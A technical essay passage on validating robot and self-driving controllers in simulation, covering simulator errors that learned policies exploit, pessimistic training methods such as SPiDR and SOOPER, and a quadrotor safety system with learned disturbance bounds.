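| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the hard obstacles, the simulator was too pessimistic about the end-to-end controller and too optimistic about the modular one. An engineer who had checked it only with the end-to-end controller might have relaxed it, which would have been the wrong correction for the modular controller.

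The team traced the modular controller's failures to perception. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The simulated depth sensor had performed better than the real one. In the unfamiliar room, the end-to-end network probably failed because the real background differed from its training images, a change the simulated images did not reproduce. Mixed reality, which kept the real sensor data, produced as many failures as the real tests in every row, though the samples are small.

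Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, also describe light, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to simulate. One added that a neural network may behave differently after it is converted to run on the vehicle's computer. The simulator would then have tested a slightly different policy from the one that drives the vehicle.

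### Why validation for one policy does not transfer

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued that this problem is fundamental. They wanted a fatality rate of about $10^{-9}$ per hour of driving, a thousand times lower than their figure for human drivers. Showing that on the road would take some 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. Driving those miles in a simulator instead would require validating the simulator.

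Suppose engineers have validated a simulator for a policy π, and the simulated accident probability $\hat p$ is within $10^{-9}$ of the real one, $p$. They now replace π with a new policy π′. With probability $10^{-8}$, π′ does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. Because π never did this, the simulator may not model how people would react, even if it is accurate for π. Its error for π′ would then be ten times the tolerance the engineers thought they had established. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

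A short inequality shows where the validation goes wrong. Let $B$ be the set of situations that the simulator models incorrectly, and let $P_\pi(B)$ be the probability that a run of π enters one of them. Runs that stay out of $B$ end the same way in simulation and in reality, so

$$|p(\pi)-\hat p(\pi)|\le P_\pi(B).$$

If π hardly ever enters $B$, the two accident rates agree no matter how wrong the simulator is in $B$. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the simulator is reliable for a new policy that enters $B$ often.

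Simulated and real failure rates can also be close because errors cancel. The end-to-end controller in the model car failed 5 of 13 runs in simulation and 3 of 13 in reality, but all the simulated failures came from the hard obstacles and all the real ones from the unfamiliar room.

### Does the argument defeat a worst-case bound?

Agreement between average accident rates describes one policy. A cautious simulator can instead make a claim about every action. Suppose that for each state $x$ and each allowed action $a$, it computes a set $\hat F(x,a)$ that contains every state the real system could reach next:

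$$x_{t+1}\in\hat F(x_t,a_t)\quad\text{for all states } x_t \text{ and all allowed actions } a_t .$$

Applying this bound at each step gives an over-approximation of the reachable set for the whole run. A safety proof based on that set is valid whichever policy chose the actions, because the bound covers every allowed action, including any odd ones π′ takes.

The argument therefore rules out a bound that engineers have measured only on the runs of π, but not a simulator with a true worst-case bound. So the bound has to come from knowledge that holds for all actions, such as the most force a motor can produce or the range of possible friction.

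That knowledge is hard to use for traffic, because the set must also contain everything that other drivers might do. The only certain limits on a human driver are physical. A car driving alongside, 1.5 m away, can close the gap in about 0.7 seconds if its tyres can supply a sideways acceleration of 0.7 g. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others, for which no action rules out a collision. A simulator that allowed for every physically possible manoeuvre would be cautious but useless, because it would reject any policy that ever drives in such traffic.

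Their own proposal assumes that other drivers make only reasonable mistakes, and requires the self-driving car never to cause an accident. This makes useful policies possible again, but the odd action can then provoke another driver to react outside the assumed limits. If that leads to an accident, their rules may not count it against the car, even though it injures people.

Cameras cause a similar difficulty. A policy that reacts to images needs a bound on every image it might receive, and physics gives no convenient limit on how an unfamiliar room can look. The 2016 rescue robot had an easier problem because a pallet does not react to a strange manoeuvre, and the policy used only two measurements, whose errors engineers could in principle bound.

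### Robots that learned to slide along walls

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors described a hypothetical policy that depended on a simulator's mistake, and Kadian, Truong and colleagues found real ones in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). They studied Habitat, a simulator in which learned policies steer a robot through indoor scenes to a given point. The team scanned a laboratory room in 3D and tested nine policies in both the room and its simulated copy, with three arrangements of obstacles. Half of the 810 runs used a real wheeled robot called LoCoBot.

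Habitat let a simulated robot slide along a wall after driving into it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact. Many simulators and game engines allow sliding because it makes control smoother for human players. Policies trained by reinforcement learning learned to take shortcuts by pushing against obstacles.

The scoring further encouraged this shortcut because Habitat rewarded short routes and measured each step as a straight line from start to end. If the robot slid around a corner during a step, that line passed through the wall, so the recorded route could be shorter than the shortest possible route.

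The team then tried 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The simulator matched reality best with sliding off and no noise.

| Measure | Sliding on (original setting) | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of simulated and real success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of simulated and real route scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

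(The route score, called SPL, is the success rate weighted by how short the route was.)

With sliding on, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Turning that one setting off removed much of the disagreement. The choice of simulator is also subject to simulation optimisation bias. The team picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and real runs that they then used to report the result, so the improved figures are probably slightly too favourable.

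The best setting had no noise, which Kadian and colleagues took as a sign that their noise model may not match the real robot.

Only three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. Averaging the reported route scores within each group shows how much that mattered.

| Average route score | Trained with sliding (3 policies) | Trained without sliding (6 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with sliding | 0.77 | 0.63 |
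| Simulator without sliding | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Real robot | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The simulator with sliding overestimated both groups' scores, by 0.16 for the policies trained with sliding and by 0.08 for the others. This twofold difference is only suggestive, because the groups also differed in training noise and three policies is a very small sample. Without sliding, the simulator slightly underestimated both groups' scores. Only one of the nine policies then scored higher in simulation than in reality, although nobody had intended the simulator to be pessimistic.

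A follow-up by an overlapping group, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), left sliding disabled so that the robot "cannot cheat in simulation". Other simulator defects are just as easy to overlook. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a learned controller's manoeuvre in simulation with the same manoeuvre on a real vehicle. The real runs used about half of the available tyre friction. The simulated ones reached 10.4 times the limit, an acceleration of about 4.9 g that no tyre can produce on asphalt. The defect became visible only when the researchers compared the two sets of measurements. A search in that simulator could easily settle on a policy that needs this impossible grip.

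Simulated and real results can agree much better for policies that never trained in the simulator, because they had no opportunity to exploit its errors. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over more than 1,500 paired tests of robots handling objects, using policies that had learned from real data. Training outside the simulator does not ensure agreement, however, as Jain, Zhang and colleagues still found a poor correlation for general-purpose robot policies.

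### Why a search finds the simulator's errors

Engineers usually validate a simulator with a sample of policies they already have. If an error like sliding benefits one policy in 1,000, testing 100 random policies has about a 10% chance of revealing it. A learning algorithm, by contrast, keeps whatever raises the score and tries variations on it, so once it finds a slight benefit from touching a wall, it moves towards policies that slide more.

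If one of the 120 policies that the simulator passed in the earlier example is unsafe, an engineer who picks a passed policy at random has a 0.8% chance of getting it. But if the simulator's error gives that policy the highest score, an engineer who picks the top scorer will always get it. The simulator's error rate over the whole set is the same in both cases.

A search favours policies that the simulator overrates, so tests on the real machine reveal mostly optimistic errors. This may partly explain why the tracked robot of 2018 scored lower on real obstacles than in simulation in all four iterations. Pessimistic errors go unnoticed because the search drops the policies that would expose them.

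For a policy trained in LGSVL, the share of runs that pass in simulation but are unsafe on the track would therefore probably be higher than the one in 15 that Fremont's team found with Apollo. Testing such policies on the track would give a fairer figure, but it would hold only until the next round of training. Once engineers correct the simulator error that the last policy exploited, training will favour policies that exploit the remaining errors.

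## Policies trained to avoid what the simulator predicts badly

Engineers can penalize a policy during training for entering situations where the simulator's predictions are doubtful, instead of correcting the simulator's errors one at a time. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", builds a training method on this idea and tests it on a model race car and a four-legged robot. This caution reduces performance, but that loss is easier to measure than the loss from rejecting safe policies with a veto.

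The method treats safety as a budget. At each step the policy earns a reward and may incur a cost, for example for touching an obstacle. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less. If $J_p(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy π in a system with dynamics $p$, and $C_p(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, training looks for

$$\max_\pi J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_p(\pi)\le d,$$

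where $d$ is the budget. This is a weaker kind of safety than in the rescue-robot experiment, where one forbidden event made a policy unsafe. If a crash costs 10 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten is still within budget, leaving discounting aside.

### Why plain domain randomization breaks the budget

Domain randomization limits only the average cost over many simulators. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of them and 9 in the other half averages 4.5, which is within a budget of 5, but its cost is 9 on a real machine that resembles the second half. Widening the range of simulators does not solve this problem. When As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 in a simulated race-car task, the trained policies still exceeded the budget on the test car.

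The simulators can also share an error. Domain randomization can then fail however small the error is, as a small example by As and colleagues proves. A robot chooses once between two actions and then ends up permanently in one of two states. One state yields one unit of reward and one of cost at every step, and the other yields neither. I fill in the numbers here with γ = 0.9 and a cost budget of 4.95. With this γ, the total discounted reward and cost of the costly state are 9 units each.

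| | Chance of the costly state in every simulator | Cost in simulation | Chance in reality | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold action | 55% | 4.95 | 60% | 5.40 |
| Timid action | 50% | 4.50 | 55% | 4.95 |

Training picks the bold action because it gets more reward and stays just within the limit in simulation. A search for the highest reward tends to go right up to the limit, so even a tiny error in the wrong direction is enough to exceed it.

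### Turning disagreement into a cost

As and colleagues start from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{p^*}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_\xi\, C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\;+\;\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E\big[D(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

Here $p^*$ is the real dynamics and $\hat p_\xi$ is a simulator with parameters ξ. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to shift the simulator's predicted next states to match the real ones. $L$ is the most that future cost can change per unit change in the state. The factor γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99, accounts for how one-step errors add up over a run. The expectation of $D$ covers only the states and actions the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can keep the extra term small by staying where the simulator predicts well.

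Nobody can compute $D$ without knowing the real dynamics. SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators in its place:

1. The program draws a batch of simulators with random parameters and runs the current policy in each.
2. At every step of a run, it also gives the current state $s$ and action $a$ to $n$ other randomised simulators, each of which predicts the next state.
3. It computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state and adds the variances up. The sum is $v(s,a)$.
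4. It replaces the cost $c$ with $\tilde c=c+\lambda v(s,a)$, where λ sets the degree of pessimism, and continues the run.
5. An ordinary algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning then improves the policy, using $\tilde c$ as the cost.

The earlier braking example can be run in three simulators with friction coefficients of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After 0.1 s of full braking from 10 m/s, they predict speeds of 9.61, 9.41 and 9.22 m/s, with a variance of 0.026. Gentle braking at 0.3 g needs less grip than any of the three simulated roads offers, so all three simulators predict 9.71 m/s and the variance is zero. The penalty therefore pushes the policy towards gentle braking, which takes 17 m to stop the vehicle.

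A worst-case search over friction would let the vehicle wait until it is 12.7 m from the obstacle and then brake fully, because it would still stop in time on all three roads. SPiDR penalizes the uncertainty even where every possible outcome is harmless, and the standard simulation metric has the same weakness.

### What the guarantee assumes

If the penalty is at least as large as the true discrepancy term at every state and action, then every policy's penalised cost is an upper bound on its real cost. Any policy whose penalised cost is within the budget therefore also has a real cost within the budget. Such a penalty makes the simulator cautious about average costs.

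Whether disagreement among simulators gives a large enough penalty is a separate matter, and As and colleagues need several assumptions to show it. Future cost must change smoothly with the state. (In the experiment with the four-legged robot, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint passes a limit, so this does not strictly hold there.) The state space must be bounded. The KL divergence between the real dynamics and the mixture of simulators must be at most some ε, which rules out any real behaviour to which the simulators give zero probability. The predictions must also always differ by some minimum amount. With high probability, the largest discrepancy is then at most

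$$C_1v(s,a)+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n .$$

Only the term with $v$ appears in SPiDR's penalty, so λ has to be large enough to cover the other terms. Nobody knows ε in advance. With eight simulators, the term with $C_3$ in the proof exceeds the greatest distance that the state space allows, so the inequality is true but uninformative. The theory shows that a large enough λ exists, but the engineer has to find it.

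Training a policy to avoid what the simulators predict badly is hard when they all share an error. If the real brakes respond 0.2 s late and no simulator models the delay, they all still agree about gentle braking, so the penalty stays at zero. With the delay, a policy that starts to brake gently 17 m from the obstacle hits it at about 3.4 m/s.

As and colleagues recommend measuring the typical size of $v$ during training and choosing candidate values of λ that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The engineer starts on the real machine with the largest candidate and lowers it until the measured cost comes close to the budget. The safety of the first real run therefore depends on someone's judgement of how good the simulator is. Later runs recover performance lost to the initial caution.

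### What happened on the car and the robot

The race car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of a collision grew with the car's kinetic energy. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands for speed and turning. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit. The team trained every policy in simulation only, then ran five trials on the car and ten per policy on the robot.

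| | Plain domain randomization | SPiDR |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in simulation, both machines | within budget | within budget |
| Real cost, race car | far over budget | within budget |
| Real cost, Go1 | far over budget | within budget |
| Real reward, race car | lower | higher |
| Reward lost in transfer, Go1 | about the same | about the same |

On the car, caution improved performance. The policies trained with plain domain randomization drove fast and often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower policies stopped at it. The Go1 results are also good, but exceeding 75% of a joint's range is a milder failure than a fall. The team chose to limit joint positions because they are easy to measure accurately.

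An earlier robust method called RAMU followed the commands in 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR's policies never fell. This comparison gives SPiDR an advantage, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomization. The contrast between SPiDR and plain domain randomization is more convincing, because it also appeared when the team repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm.

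The team also tried simply training with a smaller budget, but the real car still broke the original limit with a budget of 7.5 and even with a budget of zero. At zero, the learning algorithm never found a policy that met the constraint in simulation. A smaller budget acts like an equal penalty in every state, so it also restricts the policy where the simulator is accurate.

Simulated tests gave the team more control over the gap. They trained policies for six tasks and tested each on a system that differed in a way the training had not covered. A pole on a cart had a fixed length in training and a varying one in the test. The race-car policies were trained on a model without tyre forces and tested on one with them. SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks, while plain domain randomization and training in a single unvaried simulator both exceeded it on all six. On the race car, SPiDR was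 the only method that stayed within budget.

Surprisingly, SPiDR passed these tests even though its simulators never varied the property that changed. A likely reason is that a state that is very sensitive to one parameter is often sensitive to others too. When the team mapped $v$ for the pole on the cart, it was highest near the upright position, where any small disturbance tips the pole over. This tendency is useful, but the late brakes show that engineers can't rely on it.

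Caution in simulation reduced reward only modestly. SPiDR's rewards came close to the best achievable on the test system in four of the six tasks (a walking humanoid, a running quadruped, a two-legged walker and the race car). As and colleagues do not make that claim for the cart-pole or for a navigation task with movable obstacles. They also found that the penalty was large enough to cover the required cost in all six tasks, but only barely for the humanoid, which fits with that policy's high reward. In a separate cart-pole test, λ = 0.6 kept the policy within budget at every size of mismatch they tried, though the amount of reward lost depended on the mismatch.

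### A cautious policy as the fallback for a bolder one

A policy trained this way stays as cautious as the simulator's uncertainty made it, even after the machine has been running for months. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses real runs to recover the performance lost to this caution. Its method, SOOPER, needs a conservative policy to start from, which can come from a simulator or stored data. It keeps that policy as a fallback and trains a less cautious one using a model learned from the machine's behaviour.

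Before the machine takes an action proposed by the bolder policy, the program estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy $\hat\pi$ for the rest of the run:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_p\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The learned model supplies the predicted states and its own uncertainty σ, and $\lambda_p$ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. The machine takes the proposed action only if the cost so far plus the discounted estimate is below the budget. Otherwise the fallback chooses the action.

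Suppose the budget is 10 and a run has already cost 4. The model predicts a further cost of 3 if the robot takes a shortcut and then follows the fallback, and its uncertainty adds 4. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the robot does not take the shortcut. After the robot has driven more nearby, the uncertainty adds only 1, which lowers the total to 8, and the robot may take the shortcut. If the predicted cost of 3 was right, the first decision was a false rejection that real data corrected.

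The bolder policy trains on rollouts from the learned model. Each rollout ends as soon as the real machine would switch to the fallback, and the policy receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback unless it has no better option. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the costs stayed high. A bonus for visiting uncertain states that the rule already permits leads the policy to collect the data that will let it go further.

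Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every learning episode stays within the budget. The proof requires a fallback that is safe under every model considered plausible at the start, and a learned model whose error bars contain the true dynamics at every state and action. The quadrotor experiment in the next section shows what the second requirement involves for a Gaussian process. In practice, Wendl's team measured uncertainty by the disagreement among a set of neural networks, which comes with no such proof.

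They also bound the regret, which is the reward lost to caution while the machine learns, measured over $N$ episodes against the best safe policy. The bound grows as $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. If Γ stayed constant, the bound on the average loss per episode would be a tenth as large after 100 episodes as after one. But Γ grows with $N$, and the bound guarantees that the average loss shrinks towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$.

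### How cautious should the fallback be?

On a real race car, SOOPER started from a cautious policy trained in a simulator and stayed within budget throughout learning in all five repetitions. By the end, it earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy, which had therefore been earning about half of what a safe policy could earn on that car. Part of the gain probably came from learning how this particular car handles, so caution alone may have reduced the reward by less than half.

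In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues trained three fallbacks with different levels of caution, each pessimistic enough for a different size of sim-to-real gap. The three started with different rewards, but SOOPER reached roughly the same final reward from each without exceeding the budget. An overly cautious fallback thus lowered reward early in learning, but little or not at all by the end. An engineer who can let the machine keep learning therefore has a good reason to start with too much caution.

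A further test on the cart-pole varied $\lambda_p$, which sets how pessimistic the switching rule is. Larger values kept the policy within the budget more consistently, while smaller values gave somewhat higher rewards. Here the loss of reward does not simply disappear with training, because the same rule still applies to every action, but it shrinks as the model becomes less uncertain.

The choice of fallback also affects how fast the robot learns. In another navigation task, the team halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find, and compared a fallback trained on the larger goal with one that only braked. Both kept the robot within budget, but it learned more slowly with the braking fallback. Stopping is usually easy to justify as safe, but a robot that stops earns no reward and sees nothing new.

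These experiments measure safety as an average over runs, 128 at a time in most of the simulated tasks. Wendl and colleagues leave it to future work to set limits that hold with high probability in particular states. Their method also assumes that someone can return the machine to a starting position after each episode, which Pecka's thesis proposal ruled out for a robot in the field.

### The simulator's verdict as a starting belief

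*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) had already used real trials to revise a simulator's safety estimates, but for whole policies instead of single actions. It first builds a collection of policies in simulation, each for a different outcome, such as sending a hockey puck to a different spot on a table. It runs every candidate under many values of friction, mass and other properties, and records the candidate's worst safety score. For each outcome, it keeps the candidate whose worst score is highest.

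An ordinary cautious simulator would stop there and reject every policy below some threshold. SafeAPT instead uses the simulated scores as the starting prediction of a Gaussian process, which then learns how real scores differ from simulated ones. A policy with outcome $x$ may run on the robot only if

$$\mu(x)-\kappa\,\sigma(x)\;\ge\;c_{\min},$$

where μ is the predicted safety score, σ its uncertainty, κ a multiple that the engineer chooses and $c_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable score. Among the policies that pass, the robot tries the one with the largest expected improvement in reward. The program then updates its predictions and applies the filter again.

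Testing one policy on the robot can reverse the rejection of another. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, κ = 2 and the uncertainty is 0.1 for every policy. Policy A has a simulated score of 0.80, so its lower limit is 0.60 and it may run. Policy B has a simulated score of 0.65, so its lower limit is 0.45 and the filter rejects it. Suppose also that the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 because the outcomes are similar, and that measurement noise is negligible. After the robot runs A, the prediction for B shifts by 0.8 times the difference between A's measured and simulated scores, and the uncertainty about B falls to $0.1\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.06$. If A scores 0.80 as predicted, B's lower limit rises to 0.53 and the filter accepts it.

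| Real score of A | Predicted score of B | Lower limit for B | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | 0.65 | 0.45 | Rejected |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.45 | Rejected |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.53 | May run |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | May run |

B becomes acceptable even if A scores exactly what the simulator predicted, because the agreement makes the simulator more credible for similar policies. SafeAPT therefore avoids part of the apple-tasting problem, since the robot can learn that a rejected policy is acceptable without running it. The effect is limited to similar policies. If the correlation were only 0.1, a score of 0.90 for A would raise B's limit to just 0.46, and B would stay rejected. A safe policy may never be permitted if its outcome doesn't resemble that of any permitted policy.

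The Gaussian process compares policies by their outcomes, so it predicts similar errors in the safety scores of two shots that send the puck to neighbouring spots. If one of them swings the arm much closer to the edge of the table, that prediction could be wrong and the filter could accept an unsafe policy. The filter also depends on the simulator being roughly right at the start. If the real score of A were 0.40, the robot would find out only by running it. Kaushik and colleagues therefore claim that their method reduces safety violations compared with three others, not that it prevents them. They report that the robot found good policies within a few minutes of real interaction.

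### Comparing a new policy with the old one

A cautious test can reject fewer good policies, without any new trials, if it compares the new policy with a baseline. Many machines already run a policy that people accept as safe, so it may be enough to know that the new one is no worse. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) studies this problem for a model whose errors have known limits. Its safety condition concerns overall performance, which includes accidents only if the score counts them.

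The obvious cautious test bounds each policy separately. It accepts the new policy π only if its worst possible score is at least as high as the baseline's best possible score. Petrik and his co-authors instead compare both policies in the same possible world ξ and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big[\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big].$$

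Here ρ is the score, $\pi_B$ is the baseline and Ξ contains every model that the known error limits allow. If the true system is in Ξ and the minimum is not negative, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline on that system.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses two corridors, and its safety is measured in hard bumps per 100 trips. The engineers know the first corridor well, but they don't know whether the floor of the second has good or poor grip. The baseline has 3 bumps in the first corridor, and a new way of driving would have 2. In the second corridor, the baseline has 2 bumps on good grip and 6 on poor grip. Policy A changes only the driving in the first corridor. Policy B makes the same change but also drives faster in the second corridor, where it has 1 bump on good grip and 8 on poor grip.

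| Bumps per 100 trips | Good grip | Poor grip | Separate bounds | Same world for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 9 | – | – |
| Policy A | 4 | 8 | Rejected (8 against 5) | Accepted (1 fewer either way) |
| Policy B | 3 | 10 | Rejected (10 against 5) | Rejected (1 more on poor grip) |

The separate test rejects A because it compares A on a poor floor with the baseline on a good one, although both would run on the same floor. Comparing both policies in the same world cancels whatever they have in common, so uncertainty about the second corridor no longer counts against a change in the first. This comparison still rejects B, which could actually be worse than the baseline.

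The joint test accepts more policies without being less cautious. It accepts every policy that the separate test accepts, because the new policy's smallest advantage over the baseline in any one world is at least its worst score minus the baseline's best score. The method can also combine policies, using new behaviour where the model is accurate and keeping the baseline elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues show that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and they propose an approximate algorithm.

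The joint test gives no absolute limit. With a budget of 7 bumps, a worst-case test would reject both A and the baseline. An engineer who accepts A relies on the baseline's record, which covers only the floors the robot has already driven on.

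## The quadrotor that learned its own disturbance model

A model fitted to recordings has the same limitation as a baseline policy's record. The rescue-robot team cited two papers when they chose a physics simulator over a Gaussian process. In one of them, a Gaussian process was part of the safety system of a real quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, but it modeled only the forces that the known equations of flight left out.

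### Why measurements alone certify nothing new

Suppose an engineer is tuning a single gain $a$, between 0 and 10, in a quadrotor's altitude controller. The safety score $g(a)$ is how far the quadrotor stays above a height limit during a test flight, so a negative score is unsafe. At $a=2$ the engineer measures a score of 0.30 m.

This measurement gives no information about $a=2.1$ unless the engineer assumes something about how $g$ behaves between the two gains. Even if the engineer tests gains 0.01 apart and every score is positive, $g$ can still drop below zero between two neighbouring gains.

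A known maximum slope $L$ rules out such a dip:

$$|g(a)-g(a')|\le L\,|a-a'| .$$

With $L=0.2$ m per unit of gain, the score is at least $0.30-0.2\,|a-2|$, which is positive for gains between 0.5 and 3.5. The engineer can then safely test a gain of 3.5. If the score there is 0.36 m, the certified range extends to 5.3.

| Assumed maximum slope (m per unit of gain) | Gains certified by the first test |
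|---|---|
| No limit | 2 only |
| 0.4 | 1.25 to 2.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 5 |

Every row uses the same measurement with a different assumed slope. If the true slope can reach 0.4 and the engineer assumed 0.2, the score at a gain of 3.5 could be −0.30 m, and accepting that gain would then be a false acceptance. Assuming too steep a slope is safe but causes false rejections.

Even with a correct slope limit, the number of tests grows quickly with the number of gains. If every test gives a score of 0.30 m and the slope limit is 0.2, four tests can cover one gain. A controller with six gains, the same number of parameters as the rescue robot's policy, would need at least 17,000 tests.

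### Known equations and a learned remainder

Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, proposed the quadrotor's safety system in 2014. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, developed it further. The experiments concerned vertical flight, for which the later paper uses the model

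$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=k_Tu+k_0-9.8+d(x).$$

Here $x_1$ is the altitude, $x_2$ the vertical speed and $u$ the thrust command, between 0 and 1. The team found the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by putting the vehicle on a scale and recording how much lighter it became at different thrusts. The disturbance $d(x)$ is the acceleration that the rest of the equation doesn't account for, and it may vary with altitude and speed.

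The program measures $d$ in flight by subtracting the predicted acceleration from the observed one. It fits a Gaussian process to these differences and takes a 95% interval at each state as the bound on the disturbance. The interval is narrow where the vehicle has flown often and widens elsewhere.

The next step is a reachability analysis, which treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. For each state $x$, the program computes $V(x)$, the smallest distance to the floor or ceiling that the vehicle would reach if the controller always chose the best thrust and the disturbance always took its worst value within the bound. The safe set contains the states where $V$ is at least zero. Any learning algorithm may fly the vehicle inside this set, but a backup controller takes over at the edge and applies the best thrust from the game.

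Suppose that without any disturbance, full thrust can slow a falling quadrotor at 6 m/s². With a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², the backup controller is guaranteed only 4.5 m/s² of deceleration, so a vehicle falling at 2 m/s needs 0.44 m to stop. If flight data narrow the bound to ±0.3 m/s², it needs only 0.35 m, so the learning algorithm may fly closer to the floor. But if the true disturbance near the floor is −3 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking 0.44 m above the floor still hits it at about 1.2 m/s.

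Like other worst-case guarantees, this one holds for every policy the learning algorithm might try. It needs the true disturbance to stay within the bound only along one complete contour of $V$ between the vehicle's present state and the floor. The vehicle must cross that contour to reach the floor, and the backup controller can keep it from doing so, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

A 95% interval applies to each state separately, so it does not guarantee 95% confidence across even one whole contour. If the disturbances at 20 points on a contour were independent, all 20 would lie within their intervals only 36% of the time. Neighbouring states have similar disturbances, so the true probability is higher, but it is hard to compute. Fisac and colleagues note that numerical methods can handle only about 25 points at once.

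They therefore flew with a simpler check. The program kept updating the probability that the disturbance at the current state was within the bound, and handed control to the backup if that probability fell too low. This check guarantees nothing about states further along the path. Akametalu and colleagues had used a similar rule, which shrinks the safe set whenever a measured disturbance nears the edge of its interval.

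### How learning changed the safe set

Fisac and colleagues began with a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and set all the learning controller's weights to zero in mid-air, which sent the quadrotor into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the backup controller applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learning controller could make the quadrotor climb towards its target, and after about 60 the quadrotor roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

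The vehicle never crashed, but the learning algorithm learned little while the backup was flying, because it improves by observing the effects of its own commands. Akametalu and colleagues reduced this problem in a simulation of a pole on a cart by penalising the algorithm for approaching the edge of the safe set. The backup then intervened less often, and the algorithm learned to swing the pole up sooner.

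In their next flight, Fisac and colleagues let the program replace the fixed bound with learned ones.

| Safe set | Source of the disturbance bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fixed at ±1.5 m/s² | Smaller than necessary |
| Second | First 10 seconds of flight | Too large, and the backup intervened several times |
| Third | First 20 seconds of flight | Between the other two, with no further interventions for lack of confidence |

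The quadrotor eventually left the first safe set but was always inside the final one, even before the program had computed it. Under the final model, the fixed bound had wrongly classified some of the states the quadrotor visited as unsafe.

The second set was too large, since it included states from which the vehicle might have been unable to avoid the floor. The safe set that Akametalu and colleagues learned from their first flight was also too large, and the program began to shrink it five seconds into the second flight. Both flights stayed safe because the program checked the learned bound against new measurements and had a backup controller based on the equations of flight. The Gaussian process alone would have allowed the vehicle into states wrongly marked as safe.

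### When conditions departed from the model

Akametalu and colleagues then gave the program a fixed bound ten times smaller than before, which was wrong everywhere. A standard reachability method, which never checks its bound in flight, let the quadrotor hit the ground twice. When the program did check its bound in flight, it immediately detected that the disturbances were outside it. It kept shrinking the safe set until the vehicle had retreated to the state with the highest computed safety value, then learned a new bound. The new safe set was about as large as the cautious one from the earlier experiment.

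Fisac and colleagues also tested a change in conditions during flight. They used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s², which amply covered the model's error in still air. After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the ground, pointed at the vehicle. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly when it flew without the check. When the check was active, the backup took over as soon as the measured disturbance did not match the model, and the vehicle avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

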